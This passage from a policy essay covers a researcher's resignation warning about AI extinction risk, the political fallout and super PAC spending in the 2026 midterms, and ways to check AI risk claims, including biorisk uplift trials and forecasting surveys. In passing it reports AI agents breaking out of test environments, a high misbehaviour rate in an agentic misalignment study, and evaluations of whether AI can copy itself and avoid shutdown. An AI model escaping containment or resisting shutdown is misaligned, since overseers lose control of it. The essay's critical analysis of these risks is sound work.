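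Coxon called Anthropic's safety work earnest and did not accuse the company of hiding anything. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, though he expected competition to force it to cut corners. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized him for offering no screenshots, emails or specific examples, and for proposing no legislation. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because, he says, he was repeating in public what AI researchers tell each other in private.

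Curi reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and it later passed 170 million. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of readers was smaller. No earlier resignation had come close. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike had led a safety team and was far better known than Coxon.

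Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the same evening that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Anthropic's Samuel Marks backed Coxon too, and Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Benton had left Anthropic for METR in late August, though some coverage presented him as a current employee. By the Journal's account, he had also been on the British Olympiad team with Coxon. He is an informed witness but not an independent one. Hubinger's support was the most important because he was publicly contradicting the idea that his own employer had the problem under control.

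Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker for a special session on AI, as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports. Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when he invited senators to his private briefing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

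The heads of AI companies disagreed about whether to slow development. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same, according to *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals did. Altman and Musk said they shared his concerns, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until at least 2027. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown. Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

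Coxon was not solely responsible for all of this. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. Altman had warned officials from the G20 countries about cybersecurity the week before. The Journal's first story also mentioned a proposal by Sanders and a House colleague to ban superintelligence. Coxon's post seems to have made these positions more urgent and much more visible, as agenda-setting theory would predict.

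When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing to China. He also said that "we'll always have something to stop them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). An industry source told the newspaper that the administration was divided, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those most concerned, and that companies were focusing on Congress instead. On 13 September Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

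David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave a better argument. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, because they needed nobody's permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The companies' reply, given in Pacing the Frontier, is that whoever slows down alone gives the lead to a less careful rival. That explains why they want a joint slowdown, but any of them can still take smaller steps alone, as Amodei showed by promising to admit evaluators.

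### The dispute over coordination

Critics on the right soon argued that the resignation was a staged campaign. Some of their evidence is not in doubt. Gizmodo notes that Coxon gave the Journal an exclusive before he posted. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a commentary that takes Sacks's side, puts the newspaper's story at 7:46 p.m. and the first post at 8:04. The reporter must have had advance notice, but this shows little beyond planning, since people often brief one newspaper before an announcement.

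The early reposts are more informative. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, the conservative group behind InfluenceWatch, traced the first three to Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, all within 15 minutes. The fourteenth came from a programme officer at Coefficient Giving. Coxon had almost no followers, so they are unlikely to have all found the post by chance. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the Moskovitz foundation. The scholarship is evidence of a link to the same circle of donors, but no one has produced evidence that a donor directed the announcement.

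On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm also works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied Pirate Wires' X post summarising the story to a conservative forum. The post cites a source with direct knowledge who said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, the institute's head, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement, which would mean that someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand.

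Pirate Wires also cited two people familiar with the arrangement and an email in which the firm tried to book an interview for Coxon. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) dates the email to 9 September, the day after the post. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the email concerned an interview on 9 September, so it could have been sent earlier. An email from the 9th would prove only that the firm helped after the post had spread. The claim that the firm was involved earlier depends on an anonymous source. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions before publication.

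Coxon has described the help he received in several ways:

- On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "whistleblowing and coming out". He answered, "Not at all."
- He told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, quotes the passage and objects that its wording leaves room for help from individuals, or for help afterwards.
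- He also told the Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread the message, though RedState says he described this as happening after the post.
- He told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community.

The last three statements are consistent with each other. Coxon's answer to Baier is hard to reconcile with them unless he took the question to be only about his decision to resign. Most viewers would have understood him to mean that nobody had helped with any of it. He could have said that the decision was his and that friends and a publicist were helping him handle the attention, which would have given Pirate Wires a much less interesting story.

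### Sincerity, help and truth

The argument about Coxon often runs together whether he meant what he said, whether he had help and whether he was right.

The evidence that Coxon was sincere is good. He told Axios that Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and he left about two months too early to keep any. The company was then seeking a listing at a valuation of $2 trillion. He still has shares in OpenAI, though. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is scornful of the whole affair, accepts in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Goertzel describes him as a long-time believer in AI catastrophe who entered the industry and chose his moment. The Journal's profile partly contradicts this. A former colleague remembered Coxon as a normal researcher who was not especially vocal about safety, and a friend had tried and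 failed to persuade him that pretraining was dangerous work.

Coxon says he was at Anthropic for four months, which matches the vesting dates he gave. Townhall says it was less than two, relying on a blogger who traced a conference photograph to 8 July. Either way, he was new there, so he is a weak witness to how Anthropic behaves under pressure over time. But he had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI, and his claims about what AI researchers believe draw on both jobs.

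By his own account he had some help, but it is unclear how much came from professionals and when it began. Companies routinely use public relations firms, and such help doesn't make a warning less accurate. It does affect what an official should infer from the reaction. Thousands of strangers spreading a post because it alarmed them is evidence of public concern, while ten friends in a group chat spreading it is not, although ten friends couldn't produce 170 million views by themselves.

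The claim about what AI builders believe is a claim of fact, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it for their part of Anthropic. Their confirmation doesn't show that most staff at the companies agree. The claim that AI will soon escape control is a forecast, and neither the lost shares nor the publicist's email can prove or disprove it. Asianet Newsable points out that Pirate Wires did not dispute the forecast.

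### Whether a crisis needs preparation

Campaigners often say that a crisis changes policy only if somebody has already done the preparatory work. The idea owes much to the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied American health and transport policy in the 1970s. He found that change tended to come when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincided. He called these openings policy windows. They usually close quickly, so officials use a proposal that already exists because they have no time to develop a new one.

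An older case shows how news of a disaster can help pass a reform that its advocates have already prepared. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill to regulate the American drug industry, and by the summer of 1962 his opponents had severely weakened it. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused terrible birth defects in Europe, and that one official had kept it off the American market. Congress passed a strong law within three months. Among other things, the law made companies prove that a drug works before selling it. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, but it passed because it was part of the reform that Kefauver and his allies had ready.

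Coxon's case supports the part of the theory about a receptive public. Lichtenberg attributes the post's unusual reach mainly to timing. People were already suspicious of the industry when one of its own researchers told them their suspicions were justified. When Hinton left Google with a similar warning in May 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and hardly anyone objected to data centres. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September surveys by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov found that at least 71 percent of respondents opposed one in their area. AI agents had also broken out of their test environments that summer.

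Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", which is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start by accident, for instance when a few large accounts happen to share a post early. It spreads true warnings as easily as false ones, so an official can't judge from 170 million views whether Coxon was right. The two explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily when the public is already anxious.

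Advocates also had proposals ready, including the FRONTIER Act, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. In Kingdon's terms, the missing part was politics, because the president and the Speaker opposed new rules and an election was weeks away.

The word "only" in the campaigners' claim is also difficult to test. Almost every reform has a few supporters who drafted something years earlier, so after any crisis somebody can claim to have prepared for it. Data centres are a partial counterexample. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction in the summer of 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Residents' anger about electricity and land mattered more than a finished legal text, and officials already had the power to refuse permission. A more defensible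 claim is that preparation affects what a government does after a crisis and how quickly, provided its leaders want to act or feel they must.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

The November elections gave both sides a chance to pressure politicians. A US super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

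Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, which was to raise so much money that legislators would hesitate to oppose the group. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. One affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm can run advertisements without naming donors. The network wants a light national framework instead of varied state laws.

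Public First, its main opponent, favours stricter rules and takes money from Anthropic and Amodei. It is therefore not fully an outsider, and a sceptic could call this a contest between two AI companies. The Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, campaigns against candidates the AI industry supports.

| Group | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled |
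| **Public First** | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| **Guardrails Alliance** | More than $1 million against each of two candidates | Both lost |

The totals for the two large groups come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit reprinted as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's success rate was 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. A group can raise its success rate by backing such candidates. Doing so doesn't show that it can decide an election, though the legislators it supported may take its calls.

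The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million, nearly twice as much, on his side. In Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin, whose group supported the RAISE Act, said that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous, and that he came within a few thousand votes. Calvin had an interest in telling it that way, and $15 million of favourable advertising must have helped too. Axios notes that Bores's rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and favours a moratorium on data centres, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Even so, other ambitious legislators might mostly remember that Bores wrote an AI law and then lost.

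Both networks spent far less on general election races. By The Intercept's count, which HR NEWS summarises, they put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept's report, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Money also has more effect in a primary, where few people vote and many have never heard of the candidates. In September Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation.

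When Leading the Future did take risks, it mostly lost. Committees linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Its Republican affiliate spent more than $500,000 on each of two House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. Public First also did badly with several Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It did better with Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both of whom will sit in the new House.

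The November election results are too weak to support the claim by Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, that they were "a crushing blow" to the campaign against regulation. Democrats won almost everywhere, and a candidate whom Leading the Future backed in a Republican seat would probably have struggled even without its support. Molly White (2026) reported in the newsletter article *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the super PACs' money came from crypto, whose main fund alone spent $166 million, so those losses are weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

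Still, the election made Leading the Future less threatening to legislators, who will fear the group only if it can defeat them. Its clearest success was a primary it won narrowly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that several Democrats won while campaigning against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who took back a Senate seat in Ohio. Politicians who watched those races may now think the industry's support would hurt them more than its opposition.

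### What voters are worried about

In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in how they voted. The second figure probably overstates the issue's weight, because people asked about a subject tend to agree that it matters. HR NEWS reported just before the election that AI ranked low when polls compared it with other issues.

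Neither question was about loss of control, and "AI and data centres" combines two subjects that voters might care about for different reasons. The strongest evidence of what moves people is about their electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents worried that data centres would raise the price of electricity.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's forum post advising campaigners, argues that money decides policy fights the public isn't following, that votes decide the ones it is, and that extinction is the message least likely to make people act. It argues that nearby, concrete harms work better, which agrees with Keck and Sikkink's finding about which causes are easiest to campaign on. Coxon's post is an exception, since it was almost entirely about extinction and reached more people than any message about electricity. But reaching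 people is easier than getting them to vote on an issue, and nobody has yet shown that the post changed a vote.

Advocates who rely on the anger over data centres take a different risk. A governor can satisfy voters furious about their electricity bills by making data centres pay for their own power, and the companies can then go on training the models that Coxon warned about.

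## Checking whether the claims are reliable

Officials who hear warnings about AI are in much the same position as foreign ministries that received the first human rights reports. In both cases, the people with the information want the government to act, and few others can check what they say. Scholars have since re-examined those reports, and the problems they found are a good guide to what can go wrong with claims about AI.

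### Accuracy in an older field

In *Transnational Information Politics* (2005), Ron, Ramos and Rodgers asked whether Amnesty International wrote most about the countries with the worst abuses. They counted its background reports and press releases from 1986 to 2000, more than 13,000, and compared the totals for 148 countries with conditions in each.

Amnesty did publish more about more repressive countries. The results imply that one step up a five-point scale of political terror went with about 80 percent more press releases and 25 percent more background reports, other things being equal. But one extra story a year about a country's abuses in both *The Economist* and *Newsweek* also went with about 24 percent more press releases. Richer countries got more press releases too, and the United States got the most. Of the ten countries with the deadliest wars, only Rwanda was among those Amnesty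 wrote about most.

Amnesty's staff gave sensible reasons for this. Abuses by powerful countries set a bad example to others, and famous cases raise money that the group can spend on obscure ones. But some staff worried that they had begun to follow the media too closely. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how serious a problem is, even if each one is accurate. Likewise, the number of papers about an AI danger partly reflects what donors fund and what journalists find interesting.

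A statistic about Liberia's civil war shows how a false claim can spread. In October 2016 a United Nations report stated that between 61.4 and 77.4 percent of the country's women and girls had been raped during the war. *Were 75 percent of Liberian women and girls raped?* (Cohen and Hoover Green, 2016) traced the higher figure to a 2004 World Health Organization survey of 412 women. About three quarters of them reported rape, but the survey had accepted only survivors of sexual or gender-based violence, so that share can't be applied to Liberian women in general. A national survey found that about 18 percent of Liberian women had experienced sexual violence at some point in their lives, which is a very high rate but far below the UN's range.

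People had many chances to correct the mistake. Mack (2012), in *Getting it Wrong About Wartime Sexual Violence*, had already criticised the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof for writing in 2009 that as many as three quarters of Liberian women were victims. The UN report even stated in a footnote that the figure might be inflated, but gave the wrong reason. Anyone could have found the error by reading how participants were chosen for the survey.

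Cohen and Hoover Green (2012), in *Dueling incentives*, attribute such errors to a conflict between an advocacy group's short-term need for drama and its long-term need for credibility. A shocking number brings attention and money now, while the harm from being wrong comes later and often falls on others, who in this case could be the victims of the next war. About 9 percent of women and girls in neighbouring Sierra Leone reported rape, a catastrophic rate that may look minor to a donor who remembers 75 percent.

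Groups that warn about AI face the same conflict. Researchers who find that a model sometimes behaves badly will get more attention by quoting the worst rate, such as the 96 percent in the agentic misalignment study. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because a reassuring result helps them release a product now and any harm will come later. Their claims of safety therefore need the same checks as the warnings. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of how companies report their chemical and biological tests. The review found that no company's report on a model met all the standard criteria.

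### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

The claim that language models could help novices create biological threats has probably influenced policy more than any other specific warning about AI. It is also one of the few that researchers have tested repeatedly with human participants. The tests measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with the other tools available.

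The best-known early warning came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

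The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject, but the conclusion went much further. No second group of students tried the same task with a search engine alone, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The exercise also didn't test whether the students could have followed the advice in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the existing research, found much of it speculative or weak in its methods.

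Officials heard the warning before anyone had published a controlled comparison. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told senators that AI might be able to fill in the missing steps within two or three years. That October, President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons and report the results to the government. Like the process rules Casper and colleagues favour, the order was meant to produce better evidence without banning anything. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

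### What the planning studies found

The think tank RAND ran the first well-known comparison of attack planning with and without a language model, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of researchers played attackers, each in one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security then scored how feasible each plan was.

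Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64 percent of the time. But a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Only four of the 15 teams were limited to the internet, and the teams' skills seemed to matter much more than their tools.

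OpenAI published a larger trial at about the same time, involving 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Those who used its GPT-4 model did slightly better on average than those with only the internet, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

In 2024, an official could correctly have said that nobody had shown a meaningful benefit from existing models. Mouton and colleagues had warned against treating their RAND study as proof that the danger was imaginary, but some people did so anyway. The researchers had tested models from the summer of 2023, had not measured how far those models were from being useful, and advised governments to keep watching.

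That advice was sound. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Bengio and colleagues told governments in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think the tests had found that the models would give such help.

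### From the screen to the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with no experience could keep cells alive or carry out a procedure without contaminating it, which a written test can't show. In the summer of 2025, their nonprofit, Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

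Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one, so the common summary that AI gave no help is too strong. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, a difference that was just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of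 the odds of success.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work on a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

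These findings are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A person can copy a correct answer from a screen, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and careful observation, which have to be learned through practice.

Two companies have since published results of their own. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, asked non-experts to plan attacks with and without an Amazon model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study confirmed a material benefit for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small planning exercise that involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Reflection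 tested whether its model helped novices more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rather than more than the internet. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding how much risk a release would add. But finding that its model helped no more than Kimi K3 would not show that either is safe, because both could help a great deal.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
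| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams writing plans | Internet only | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists and 50 students | Internet only | Small gains, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts writing plans | Public tools | No confirmed material benefit |
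| Reflection | A small group of novices writing plans | Another AI model | Not significant |

Tests so far have supported the claim that chatbots would give novices expert answers, but not the stronger claim, made in 2023, that they would open this field to people without laboratory skills. Amodei's three-year forecast, which ended in July 2026, falls between the two. Models can now supply much of the missing knowledge, but no published trial has shown a novice using it to complete the physical work.

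Officials should be careful about treating this as settled. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and it studied novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote considerably better plans with the model than with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable.

### How well experts predicted the trial

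While the Active Site trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to guess the result. The group included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI |
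|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All three groups expected AI to help a good deal more than it did. The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the groups were too small to be sure that virologists are worse forecasters in general.

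The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. After they learned the trial's result, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. This was a sensible response, because a surprising result about one of the many steps that could lead to an outbreak should change the overall estimate only a little. The small change also shows that much of each estimate was based on something other than the evidence the trial could provide.

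### Where extinction probabilities come from

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have even less evidence behind them, because nobody can run a trial. The most quoted figures come from a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in California. Katja Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied.

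The survey gave each of three groups of respondents a different version of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

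AI researchers who were surveyed gave a mean estimate of 16 percent and a median of 5 percent for the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a world in which people survive but have permanently lost power. A campaigner can truthfully cite the higher figure and a sceptic the lower one. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thought, because a minority gave very high answers that raised the mean.

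The answers also contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. Yet the median probability for loss of control was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording mattered even more elsewhere in the survey. The median estimate was 2047 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated.

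The low response rate limits what anyone can conclude from the survey, though less than critics sometimes suggest. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. If nobody who ignored the invitation agreed with them, the share among all the researchers invited would be as low as 6 percent. The true share is probably much higher, because most of the survey was about other subjects and people had other reasons to answer. We can safely say that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but not that half of them do.

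In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks, and had them spend months making forecasts, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, and the debate barely narrowed the gap.

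A smaller project the next year brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks, the worried group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent. The two groups did agree on what would change their minds. The most important question they identified was whether evaluators such as METR would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

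Newer research suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Worried researchers might conclude that sceptics haven't studied the argument, but sceptics might reply that the people who study it closely are mostly those who already found it convincing.

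The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that regularly asks several hundred people about events that are nearer and easier to measure. Governments are already using this kind of work. The forecasts in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report drew on research by the institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They pointed out that forecasters usually justify a probability in one of two ways. One is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The other is to calculate from a tested theory, as engineers and astronomers do, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal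 judgement, and stating them to a decimal place makes them look more precise than they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to rarer or more distant ones. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy on events that happen fairly often and soon, such as elections. Nobody can tell from that record whether their 0.38 percent estimate should have been 0.04 or 4 percent. A government that restricts what people may do also owes them reasons they could accept, and a stranger's hunch is not such a reason.

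People who want governments to act reply that a government that does nothing because the probability is unknown is behaving as if it were close to zero. Governments already rely on informed judgement about unprecedented events, for example when intelligence agencies assess the chance of a nuclear attack. If taken literally, even the superforecasters' figure of a 0.38 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, more than most disasters that governments prepare for would cause.

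This arithmetic works for almost any frightening story, because once the possible loss is big enough, even a tiny and badly founded probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. It can also be used to argue against slowing AI. Somebody could attach a small probability and a huge loss to the possibility that slowing AI would delay medicines or let a reckless rival take the lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers are imprecise, so no law should depend on whether the risk is 3 or 10 percent. But the surveys still show that informed people, including many with no stake in the answer, disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, and that few of them would call the risk zero. That is enough to justify light, reversible rules, such as incident reporting, but not a permanent ban.

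### Predictions that have come due

An official can't check a forecast for 2100, but many of the same people have also predicted things that should have happened by now.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about jobs, as hospitals still need radiologists |
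| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | By 2026 AI assistants would be in wide use, and the internet would have split into territories with separate propaganda and censorship | Right about the assistants, mostly wrong about the internet |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong within about a year |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
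| Gary Marcus, early 2024 | That year would bring several models as good as GPT-4, but no huge advance and no cure for false answers | Mostly right, though new reasoning models appeared late in the year |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90 percent of code within six months and nearly all of it within a year | Late, and true first at the leading AI companies |

Hinton made his prediction years before he began warning about extinction. The table can't show which side is more accurate overall, because it holds only a handful of famous predictions and people remember the bold ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a fairer test in 2025 by scoring the near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. But participants whose near-term forecasts were more accurate were not consistently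 more or less worried about extinction.

The sceptics' worst mistakes were about what AI systems would be able to do. The worried experts predicted abilities better, but often expected them to change the world faster than they did, as in radiology and the laboratory trial. A model can pass an expert's exam long before it can replace the expert or bring a beginner up to the expert's level. An official who hears that AI will have some ability by a certain date should take the forecast fairly seriously, and then ask separately how long the consequences would take to follow.

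Some important predictions can't be checked yet. Jacob Coxon warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo gives even odds that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades, a prediction that is harder to test soon. Officials could ask Narayanan and Kapoor what they would expect to see by 2028 if they were wrong.

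### A procedure for checking a claim

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that AI makes amateurs four times better at creating biological weapons. An aide could check this claim in an afternoon with the following steps.

1. Find the original. The number comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured accuracy on biology problems at a computer. Nobody in the study made anything, so the claim has already changed on its way to the minister. The Liberian statistic would have failed at this step too.

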